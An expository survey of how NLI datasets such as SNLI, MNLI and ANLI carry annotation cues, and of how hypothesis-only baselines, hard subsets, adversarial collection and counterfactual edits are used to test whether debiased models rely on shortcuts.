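# Evaluating debiasing methods for natural language inference on out-of-distribution test sets

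## The inference task, its training data and the terms used

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes one sentence, the premise, as true and judges whether another, the hypothesis, follows from it. Researchers have used the task to test language understanding since the mid-2000s, at first under the name recognising textual entailment (RTE). To judge every pair correctly, a system would have to handle negation, word order and quantifiers, and have a good deal of everyday knowledge.

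Models can also score well by relying on surface patterns in the standard datasets that predict the right answer, and they may learn little else. Debiasing methods are changes to the training data, the loss or the model meant to reduce this reliance. "Bias" here means a pattern in a dataset, not social prejudice.

The usual version of the task has three labels. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, define them by truth: entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with three hypotheses that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed as examples to the people who wrote their dataset:

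| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

### What "follows from" means

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. By that strict standard, the couch sentence doesn't contradict the sentence about the dogs, since two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit indoors. The two contradict each other only if the reader assumes, as almost any reader would, that they describe the same animals at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give a harder case, in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same boat, and neutral if they describe different boats.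 Assuming a shared event for every pair also has odd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch.

The first RTE challenge counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text with the help of common background knowledge, even if it did not follow logically (PASCAL, *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, 2005). One of its texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair as true, although they granted that he could in theory have lain wounded until 1994. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) keeps the rule that a very probable inference counts. It also describes a pilot task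 that split the old "no" into "contradicted" and "unknown", giving the three-way choice that later datasets use.

Some linguists wanted a tighter definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. For example, "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that others failed but does not entail it. Christopher Manning argued in 2006 that the task should instead feel natural to untrained people and cover the inferences they make in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski review this dispute in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* and observe that practice has moved toward Manning's position. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call the result "entailment by democracy" and worry that a model could score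 well by copying common human mistakes.

The relation that a debiased model is supposed to learn depends on human judgement, and its boundaries are unclear. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of roughly 500 pairs, and on many pairs the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. A model can miss the official label on such a pair without having relied on any surface pattern.

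The neutral label is the most troublesome. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), it covers pairs on unrelated topics, pairs where the hypothesis is only more specific than the premise, and pairs where something pragmatic blocks the inference. The distinction between neutral and entailment has also changed. The RTE organisers accepted very probable inferences as entailed, whereas the guidelines for a Hebrew dataset in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) class a plausible but unstated detail as neutral. The same paper traces this convention to how crowd workers wrote the first large dataset, rather than to a written rule.

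### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Bowman and colleagues built the first large dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from captions of Flickr photos. They used about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Tying the captions to a single photo largely removed doubt about whether they described the same thing, and asking for one new caption per label kept the labels balanced. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, with 10,000 each set aside for development and testing.

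For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test pairs, four more people chose a label. A label became the "gold" one if at least three of the five people agreed on it, and about 2% of these pairs had no gold label. All five people agreed on 58% of the pairs, and agreement was lowest for the neutral label.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method with different texts. The premises of their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI, or MultiNLI) come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Each worker again read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus has 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five of the genres. Half of the test items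 come from those five genres (the matched set) and half from the other five (the mismatched set).

### Why the writing task leaves cues

Paid workers who write many hypotheses can fall into routines, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several from the finished hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write an entailed hypothesis, workers seem to have made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal, or deleted words from it. For a neutral one they added a reason or a purpose. For a contradiction they negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. The example in the task instructions may have influenced them, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick. Hypothesis length also correlates with the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words,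 while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

A cue is a surface feature of this sort. It predicts the label in a dataset without settling whether the inference holds. Some cues sit in the hypothesis alone:

- Premise: "A girl is playing the violin on a stage."
- Hypothesis: "Nobody is making music."
- Label: contradiction.

Anyone who knew the workers' habits could guess this label from "nobody" without reading the premise, and classifiers that see only the hypothesis do beat chance on both corpora. Other cues lie in the match between the two sentences:

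- Premise: "The nurse phoned the plumber on Monday."
- Hypothesis: "The nurse phoned the plumber."
- Label: entailment.

Here every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found such complete overlap, regardless of word order, in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses and in only 0.2% of the others. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot use this cue, so even if no individual words in a dataset's hypotheses predict the label, overlap with the premise may still often predict it.

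Both labels are correct, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that their "artifacts" do not make any particular item wrong. The problem is that the corpus has too few cue-breaking items, on which following the cue gives the wrong label, compared with cue-consistent items, on which it gives the right one. For example, "The waiting room is empty" with "There is nobody in the waiting room" is an entailment despite the negation, and the nurse premise with "The plumber phoned the nurse" is neutral despite the overlap.

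Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out how a writer's habit turns into a skew. Suppose there are two labels, and that a certain word would occur equally often with each if nobody had any habits. Now let the writer discard an item that pairs the word with label 0, with probability *r*, and think of another. Among the items containing the word, all those with label 1 survive, but only a share 1 − *r* of those with label 0. Hence

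p(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

This is one half with no habit (*r* = 0) and two thirds with *r* = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *r* does. Gardner and colleagues offer this as a rough model of the outcome, not of anyone's psychology. Still, the formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more pairs in the same way does not change the skew.

More data does make the skew easier to detect. Their test compares the observed share *p̂* of one label among a word's *n* occurrences with the share *p₀* that would hold if the word carried no information, which is one third in SNLI:

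*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*).

A word that appears with one label 40% of the time has a *z* of about 1.4 after 100 occurrences, which chance could easily produce, and about 14 after 10,000. Common words with a slight lean toward one label can therefore have a higher *z* than rare words with an extreme lean. The two words most strongly associated with the neutral label in SNLI are "for" and "to".

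Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a task like NLI. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this criterion is too broad because nearly all words correlate with some label. A word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would not change the label, and a word that does affect the label may show no correlation. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the dangerous correlations requires domain knowledge. For example, "animal" predicts entailment partly because of the workers' routine, but a dog really is an animal, so a model that ignored the word would miss a valid inference. A feature with a high *z* is only a candidate for a spurious correlation, and someone still has to judge whether it affects the correct label.

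### Shortcuts and ordinary training

A cue is a property of the data, and a shortcut is a decision rule in a model that relies on a cue instead of the inference relation, for example "answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation". A dataset can contain cues that a given model ignores. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, contrast shortcuts with the "intended solution", the rule people had in mind when they set the task, and concede that what counts as intended depends on who is judging. For NLI, the intended solution is the judgement of a typical reader, which is not always clear-cut.

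Much of the work on debiasing uses the encoders BERT (Google, 2018) or RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019). An encoder turns text into vectors. Its developers first train it to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task. For NLI, the experimenter joins the premise and hypothesis into one input, adds a small layer that outputs a probability for each label, and adjusts the weights on labelled pairs.

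Ordinary training adjusts them so as to minimise the average loss over the *N* training pairs, with no debiasing:

L(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ −log p_θ(label | premise, hypothesis).

The sum runs over all the pairs, θ stands for the model's weights, and each term is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Minimising this sum is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every pair has equal weight, so a handful of cue-breaking pairs among thousands of cue-consistent ones has little effect on the average loss. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out that when a simple heuristic usually gives the correct output, the loss provides little pressure towards a more general rule.

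### Why a held-out test cannot tell a shortcut from the relation

Scores should be compared with a baseline. With three equally common labels, random guessing gives 33%. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% on SNLI's test set, and Williams and colleagues report 36.5% and 35.6% for MNLI's matched and mismatched sets. Some test sets merge neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", which makes the baseline 50% if the two remaining labels are balanced and higher if they are not. If SNLI's labels are merged this way, always answering "non-entailment" gives 66%.

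In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out items collected by the same process as the training data, typically a random split. An out-of-distribution test set differs from the training data in its items or in how cues relate to labels. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formalizes the contrast in terms of loss. A shortcut solution has low loss on the training distribution, but on some other distribution its loss is far higher than the intended solution's.

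A random split gives the test set roughly the same skew as the training set. If 95% of the pairs in a corpus are cue-consistent, about 95% of the held-out pairs will be too. Model A always follows the shortcut, so it gets those pairs right and the rest wrong, and scores about 95%. Model B uses the relation between premise and hypothesis and mislabels 5% of pairs regardless of the cue, so it also scores 95%. On a test set where half the items are cue-breaking, A's accuracy drops to 50% while B's stays at 95%.

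A perfect judge of the relation would score 100% on the held-out pairs, five points more than A. In practice, a gap of that size isn't enough to tell the two apart, because individual annotators matched SNLI's gold label only 89% of the time. Sorting the held-out pairs by cue and scoring the cue-breaking ones separately would quickly show that A relies on the cue, but that already amounts to building a different test set.

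MNLI's mismatched test set has unfamiliar genres, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same kind of instructions, so the same habits could easily have left the same cues. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Near-equal scores like these would be expected whether the model had learned the inference relation or a shortcut. A low score on another test set doesn't necessarily show that a model relied on a shortcut, because unfamiliar vocabulary or different labelling rules also lower accuracy. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, takes the decline of language models on out-of-domain NLI tests as a sign of pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. To support that interpretation, a test set has to change the link between cue and label while keeping the rest of the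 task much the same.

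## Test sets that hypothesis-only cues cannot solve

Researchers can change the link between cue and label in a test set without writing new items. If the cue is in the hypothesis, they can train a classifier on hypotheses alone, run it on the existing test set and keep only the items it misclassifies. Others have paid people to write items that a particular model gets wrong, or to edit existing items until the label changes. All three approaches weaken hypothesis-only cues, but only editing can guarantee that the cues no longer predict the label.

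### What a classifier can do without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, nearly double the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

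To find the words responsible, they ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

PMI is zero if a word and a label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. The researchers added 100 to each word-label count before computing PMI, which keeps rare words off the top of the list. For example, if the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, would have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value. Adding 100 makes its counts 110, 100 and 100 and lowers its PMI to about 0.06. A word that occurs 2,000 times, 1,680 of them in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 0.84 after the addition.

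The top words mostly reflect the workers' routines already described. Modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" are also associated with neutral, and "cat" with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is most informative at the extremes. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. No single word explains the 67%. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. Some phrases are even rarer but always occur with the same label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis with "nobody is" or "nobody has" is a contradiction.

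At about the same time, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. The network beat the majority baseline on six of them.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Pairs | Majority label | Hypothesis-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
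| MNLI (matched) | crowd workers | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | conversion of another dataset | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | conversion of another dataset | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | automatic generation, human labels | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | automatic pairing, human labels | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | rule-based rewriting, human labels | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
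| MPE | simplified captions, human labels | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | inserted or removed adjectives, human labels | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | conversion of another dataset | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains are largest where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, but the other datasets have their own cues. FN+ contains sentences in which a program replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements tend to make the sentence ungrammatical. In a sample of hypotheses that the classifier labeled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

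SPR is harder to interpret, since its hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient", which a reader can accept without any premise because experts are people. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of regularity from a worker's habit and don't consider it strictly an error. We therefore can't tell from a high hypothesis-only score how much of the predictive information is an accident of data collection and how much is knowledge of the world.

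A low score is hard to interpret as well. The four datasets on which the classifier did no better than the majority label are also the four smallest, so it may have had too few examples. SICK does have cues, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation, word overlap and more general terms were highly predictive of its labels.

### The hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues next divided each test set in two. The items that fastText labelled correctly are the easy ones, and the rest form the hard subset. They gave three strong models of the time ordinary training and scored the two parts separately. The best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy matched items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Its overall score should be the average of these, weighted by the size of each part. FastText got 53.9% of the items right, so that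 is the easy share:

0.539 × 87.6 + 0.461 × 64.1 ≈ 47.2 + 29.6 = 76.8.

The reported overall score is 77.0%. On SNLI, DIIN scored 93.4% on easy items and 72.7% on hard ones. The same calculation gives an overall score of 86.6%, compared with the reported 86.5%.

Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to the easy items. That is true of DIIN on MNLI, but partly because there are more easy items than hard ones. Easy items make up 54% of the test set and supply about 61% of DIIN's correct answers. A model that only reproduced fastText's answers would score 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones. DIIN gets some of the hard items right, so it must be doing something else as well. If hypothesis cues made no difference to DIIN, and the two parts were otherwise equally difficult, it would score about 77% on both.

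A hypothesis-only score measures cues in the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that whether a model that sees both sentences relies on those cues is a separate question. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied this question on a dataset related to SNLI, where a partial-input classifier beats the majority label by 15 points. They proposed testing full models on counterfactual inputs and concluded that the models do use the context. The gap between a full model's scores on easy and hard items is better evidence of reliance than the hypothesis-only score because it measures the full model's behavior, but this interpretation assumes that the hard items are no harder in other respects.

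### Other reasons an item can be hard

That assumption is doubtful, because a classifier's mistakes are not a random sample of the test set. The hard subset includes items with a misleading cue, items with no cue, and items with a wrong or disputed label. Suppose 50 items in a test set of 1,000 have the wrong label, and every classifier does no better than chance on them, missing about 33. Mislabelled items would then make up a tenth of the hard subset for a weak classifier that makes 330 mistakes in all, and a third for a strong one that makes only 100.

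Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, saw something similar with real models. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which

1. turns each pair of sentences into a vector with a partly fine-tuned model,
2. trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training vectors,
3. removes the items that most of these classifiers get right, and
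4. repeats the process on what remains.

Phang and colleagues filtered test data with 18 different models in turn. Unlike fastText, these models are given the premise, so the method targets more than hypothesis-only cues. Annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The scores were so close together that the ranking of the models changed from one filter to another. A model also scored especially low if the filter had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues conclude that such sets are harder for all models but may be unreliable for comparing them.

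A model can score 50% on a hard subset without reading any premises, compared with 33% for random guessing among all three labels. The hypothesis-only classifier is wrong on every item in the subset by definition, so the model only has to rule out that classifier's answer and guess between the other two labels. The same model would score 0% on the easy items. A debiasing method that pushes a main model away from the predictions of a hypothesis-only bias model could move it in this direction, which is a good reason to report the easy score next to the hard one.

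Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering training data can replace one cue with another. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed items and becomes a cue for those labels. Filtering also removes sound inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal".

A hypothesis-only filter can also miss cues that involve the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by copying each SNLI item three times, once per label, and replacing the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this dataset, because every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label, but a model that also sees the premise can score 100%. A premise-only classifier would detect this cue, so in a second version they put one code word in the premise and another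 in the hypothesis, and only the combination reveals the label.

They then looked for a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9% that the first classifier missed. In one example that only the second classifier got right, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". It correctly answers contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras tend to be smiling in the training data. Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a person, which seems too strong, since another of their examples pairs "train" with a boy playing with toys, where the noun is some evidence. But one noun is rarely enough to establish an inference, and the gain shows that a classifier can get part of the hard subset right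 by crude guessing.

### A stricter split

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, tried to select items in which a cue actively misleads. They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them, such as "A … outdoors". A pattern *b* counts as a cue for a label *l* if it occurs in at least 50 training items and

p(*l* | *b*) = count(*b*, *l*) / count(*b*) > λ,

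with λ set at 0.8 for SNLI and 0.7 for MNLI. An item goes into their hard set only if every such pattern in its hypothesis points to a wrong label, and into their easy set only if every pattern points to the right one. Items with conflicting patterns go into neither set. So do items with no pattern, whereas Gururangan's hard subset can include them whenever fastText happens to guess wrong.

All the models they tested, after ordinary training on SNLI, found the stricter set harder:

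| Model | All test items | Easy set | Hard set | Gururangan's hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (no pretrained encoder) | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 98.2% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 98.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% |

This fits the idea that misleading cues cause errors. The stricter set is small, though. Liu and colleagues give the sizes of the SNLI sets as 327 and 1,760. The paper lists the hard set as the larger one, but it must be the smaller, because patterns with λ = 0.8 point to the right label far more often than to a wrong one. With 327 items, a score of 75.8% has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.6 points.

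Items that hypothesis-only cues get wrong can also have questionable labels. In their example of a hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man pushing his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The official label is entailment, and "no" wrongly suggests contradiction. But "bare-chested" normally means shirtless, and a shirtless man may well have chest hair. A model that answered neutral would be marked wrong, even though neutral is arguably the better label.

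Without any debiasing, RoBERTa scores 82.7% on Gururangan's hard subset, ten points above DIIN. A debiased model's score on a hard subset therefore has to be compared with the score of the same encoder after ordinary training.

### Items written to defeat a model

Filtering can only select from items crowd workers have already written. In adversarial collection, people write new items until a chosen model answers wrongly. The best-known NLI dataset of this kind is ANLI, introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019).

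A writer on Mechanical Turk saw a premise of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The writer then saw the model's probabilities for the three labels. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model predicted another label, two other people checked the item, and a third broke any tie. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. In the premise of one confirmed item from round three, a rugby crowd chanted the name of a goose on the pitch. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral.

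Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and strengthened the model between them:

| Round | Model under attack | Training data of that model | Sources of premises | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT (large) | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% of items |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | the above, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models | the above, round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 8.6% |

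FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that was converted to NLI. In rounds two and three, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run.

The BERT model from round one scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong. The models from rounds two and three score 19.3% and 20.4% on their respective test sets, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. These scores are above zero because each of those rounds used a group of models, and only one of them had to get each item wrong.

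A model that writers never attacked can also fall below chance. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI alone, and it scored 25.4% on round two and 22.1% on round three, though it scored over 90% on MNLI. The low scores result from how the items were selected. Suppose writers keep only the items that model A gets wrong, and model B, which shares A's pretraining, gives A's wrong answer on 60% of them. B can score at most 40%, and if it gets half of the remaining items right, it scores 20%. A random guesser does better because its mistakes are unrelated to A's. A score below chance on such a set shows that the model resembles the one under attack, not that it is worse at inference than a random guesser.

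Comparing BERT with RoBERTa supports this explanation. When both are trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data, RoBERTa scores about four points higher on MNLI. But on round three of ANLI, where the writers attacked RoBERTa, BERT scores 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%. Phang and colleagues also found signs that ANLI disproportionately lowers the attacked model's scores, though they caution that there are too few such datasets to draw strong conclusions.

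Whether hypothesis-only cues help a classifier on ANLI depends on its training data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy with both the premise and the hypothesis, and with the hypothesis alone. "All" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

| Test set | SNLI + MNLI, both sentences | SNLI + MNLI, hypothesis only | All, both sentences | All, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 47.6% | 33.1% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
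| ANLI round 2 | 25.4% | 29.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| ANLI round 3 | 22.1% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 42.8% |
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.8% | 92.6% | 71.4% |

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI scores at or slightly below chance on ANLI, so the cues it learned don't help there, and in that sense the collection method worked. With ANLI's own training data, however, the classifier reaches 43% to 50%, so ANLI's writers left cues as well. Nie and colleagues call these scores poor and only slightly above chance, but on round one the margin is more than 16 points. In rounds two and three, adding the premise improves the score by less than three points. They take this small gain as a sign of how difficult the test items are. It also means that a model could raise its round-three score from 22% to 43% by learning how ANLI's writers phrase things.

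ANLI differs from SNLI in more than its cues. Its premises are longer, and the dataset's annotations mark more than half of the items as needing outside facts or additional reasoning. In the first round, 38% of items involve numbers or quantities. Any of these differences can lower a model's score, so a low score on ANLI alone does not show that the model relies on a shortcut.

### Small edits that change the label

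Holding everything else constant helps isolate a cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs and asked crowd workers to edit each one so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. In one version of the task, workers edited only the premise, and in another, only the hypothesis. For each original pair, they wrote a new premise and a new hypothesis for each of the two remaining labels. Other workers checked the results, and about 9% of the data was discarded.

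The premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". When one worker changed "woman" in the premise to "person", the label became neutral. The hypothesis stayed the same, so any cue in it now accompanies a different label.

Editing the premise defeats hypothesis-only classifiers by arithmetic. Such a classifier gives the same answer to a hypothesis whatever the premise is. If it was right on the original pair, it is wrong on both edited pairs. If it was wrong on the original, its answer matches one of the two other labels, so it gets exactly one of the two edited pairs right. A classifier with 69.0% accuracy on the originals should therefore score

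(100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%

on the premise-edited pairs. Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. If the original pair and its two edits go into one test set, every hypothesis-only classifier scores exactly one third, no matter which cues it has learned.

BERT, after ordinary training on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on the premise-edited ones. By the same calculation, it would have scored about 5% on the edited pairs if it had ignored the premise. So BERT does use the premise, but its accuracy falls by 36 points on sentences that differ from familiar ones by a few words. Some of the loss may be due to strained edits. For example, one worker made "A tall person on a bike" follow from a premise about a woman in a cycling race by changing the race to one for people over seven feet tall.

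Editing the hypothesis gives no such guarantee, because workers are again writing hypotheses to fit a given label and can repeat the same habits. The hypothesis-only classifier that scored 15.4% on edited premises scored 53.2% on edited hypotheses, where the majority label gives 34.6% and BERT scored 74.3%. To interpret a result on "the counterfactual SNLI data", readers therefore need to know which half it comes from. Debiasing methods also use the edited pairs as training data.

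*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general procedure. A contrast set is a test item together with a few close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. The paper proposes that the researchers who made a dataset write the variants, because they know what it is supposed to test. They do this without using a model, so that the variants don't reflect one model's weaknesses. One person can write roughly 1,000 items in about a week.

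The main measure for contrast sets is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. On sets made up of an SNLI pair and two edits of its premise, a hypothesis-only classifier always has a consistency of zero, while random guessing gives 1/27, or about 4%. Consistency falls quickly as sets grow, even when a model uses no shortcut. On NLVR2, a task of judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs, a model scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the variants, with about two variants per set. If its errors were independent, its consistency would be about 28%, close to the measured 30.1%, so the low consistency adds little to what the two accuracies already show.

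The ten datasets in that study do not include SNLI or MNLI, so its numbers don't apply to them, but two of its observations are still useful for NLI. First, on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, they scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the variants than on the originals, so the variants were not much harder for people who understood the task. Second, a model that fails a contrast set disagrees with the correct answers, but passing doesn't rule out errors on variants that nobody wrote.

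### Items written by language models

Language models are a cheap replacement for crowd workers, but the hypotheses they write can also reveal the label without the premise. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 pairs. The researchers then trained a hypothesis-only BERT classifier on each collection. The classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

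The language models also reused certain words, and did so more than the crowd workers. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by writing that people were "swimming in a pool". The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its hypotheses, 92% of the time in contradictions, so it appears in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions. The word that crowd workers used most to contradict the same premises, "sleeping", occurs 1,747 times. A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words exceeds 60% accuracy on any of the machine-written collections, but on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beats always guessing the majority label. Some of the words that predict the label in Llama's hypotheses, including "catch", came directly from the example in the instructions.

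Wrong labels don't explain the cues in GPT-4's pairs. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of those pairs and with 92.7% in a sample from SNLI, so someone checking items one at a time would have judged GPT-4's data slightly better than SNLI. The cues overlap with those in human-written hypotheses, since a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%).

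Those models are a few generations old, but the problem persists with newer ones. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write a test set about Southeast Asian culture, and in their pilot study they again found common words that predicted the label. In their final instructions, they banned those words, contradictions that merely add "not", hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and differences of more than four words in length between hypotheses for the same premise.

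The instructions were not enough, so they added a filter with two classifiers. One used only which words occurred in a pair, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI encoder. An item passed only if both classifiers mislabeled it, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the items that failed. Only 492 of 23,712 items, about 2%, passed in the first round, and three rounds of rewriting added a little over 3% more. Native speakers then reviewed the items and changed 8.9% of the labels. The finished dataset has 1,443 "normal" items that passed at once and 717 "hard" ones that passed after rewriting.

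Chomphooyod and colleagues looked for remaining cues in three ways. One was to give two large language models the hypothesis without the premise, which lowered their weighted F1 scores (close to accuracy when the labels are balanced) from 77–88% to 21–29%. From these below-chance scores, the researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple cues. This check is weaker than the one Gururangan and colleagues ran, in which fastText trained on SNLI's hypotheses and could learn what SNLI's writers tended to do. A language model that is given SEA-NLI's hypotheses for the first time cannot learn the patterns in GPT-5.2's writing, and it may answer neutral when the premise is missing. The filter could also push scores below chance, as happened with ANLI.

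Their other checks use fixed rules, and the results are less reassuring. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailment and the shortest as neutral scored 51% before filtering and 39% on the normal items, but 54% on the hard ones. They attribute the rise to a surplus of entailments among the hard items. Another rule uses the share of words the two sentences have in common and labels the pairs with the highest overlap as entailment. It scored 57% before filtering, and still scored 54% on the normal items and 40% on the hard ones.

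## HANS, a test of reliance on word overlap

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect a model's reliance on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for it. In each of its 30,000 items, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the items, so complete overlap doesn't predict the label.

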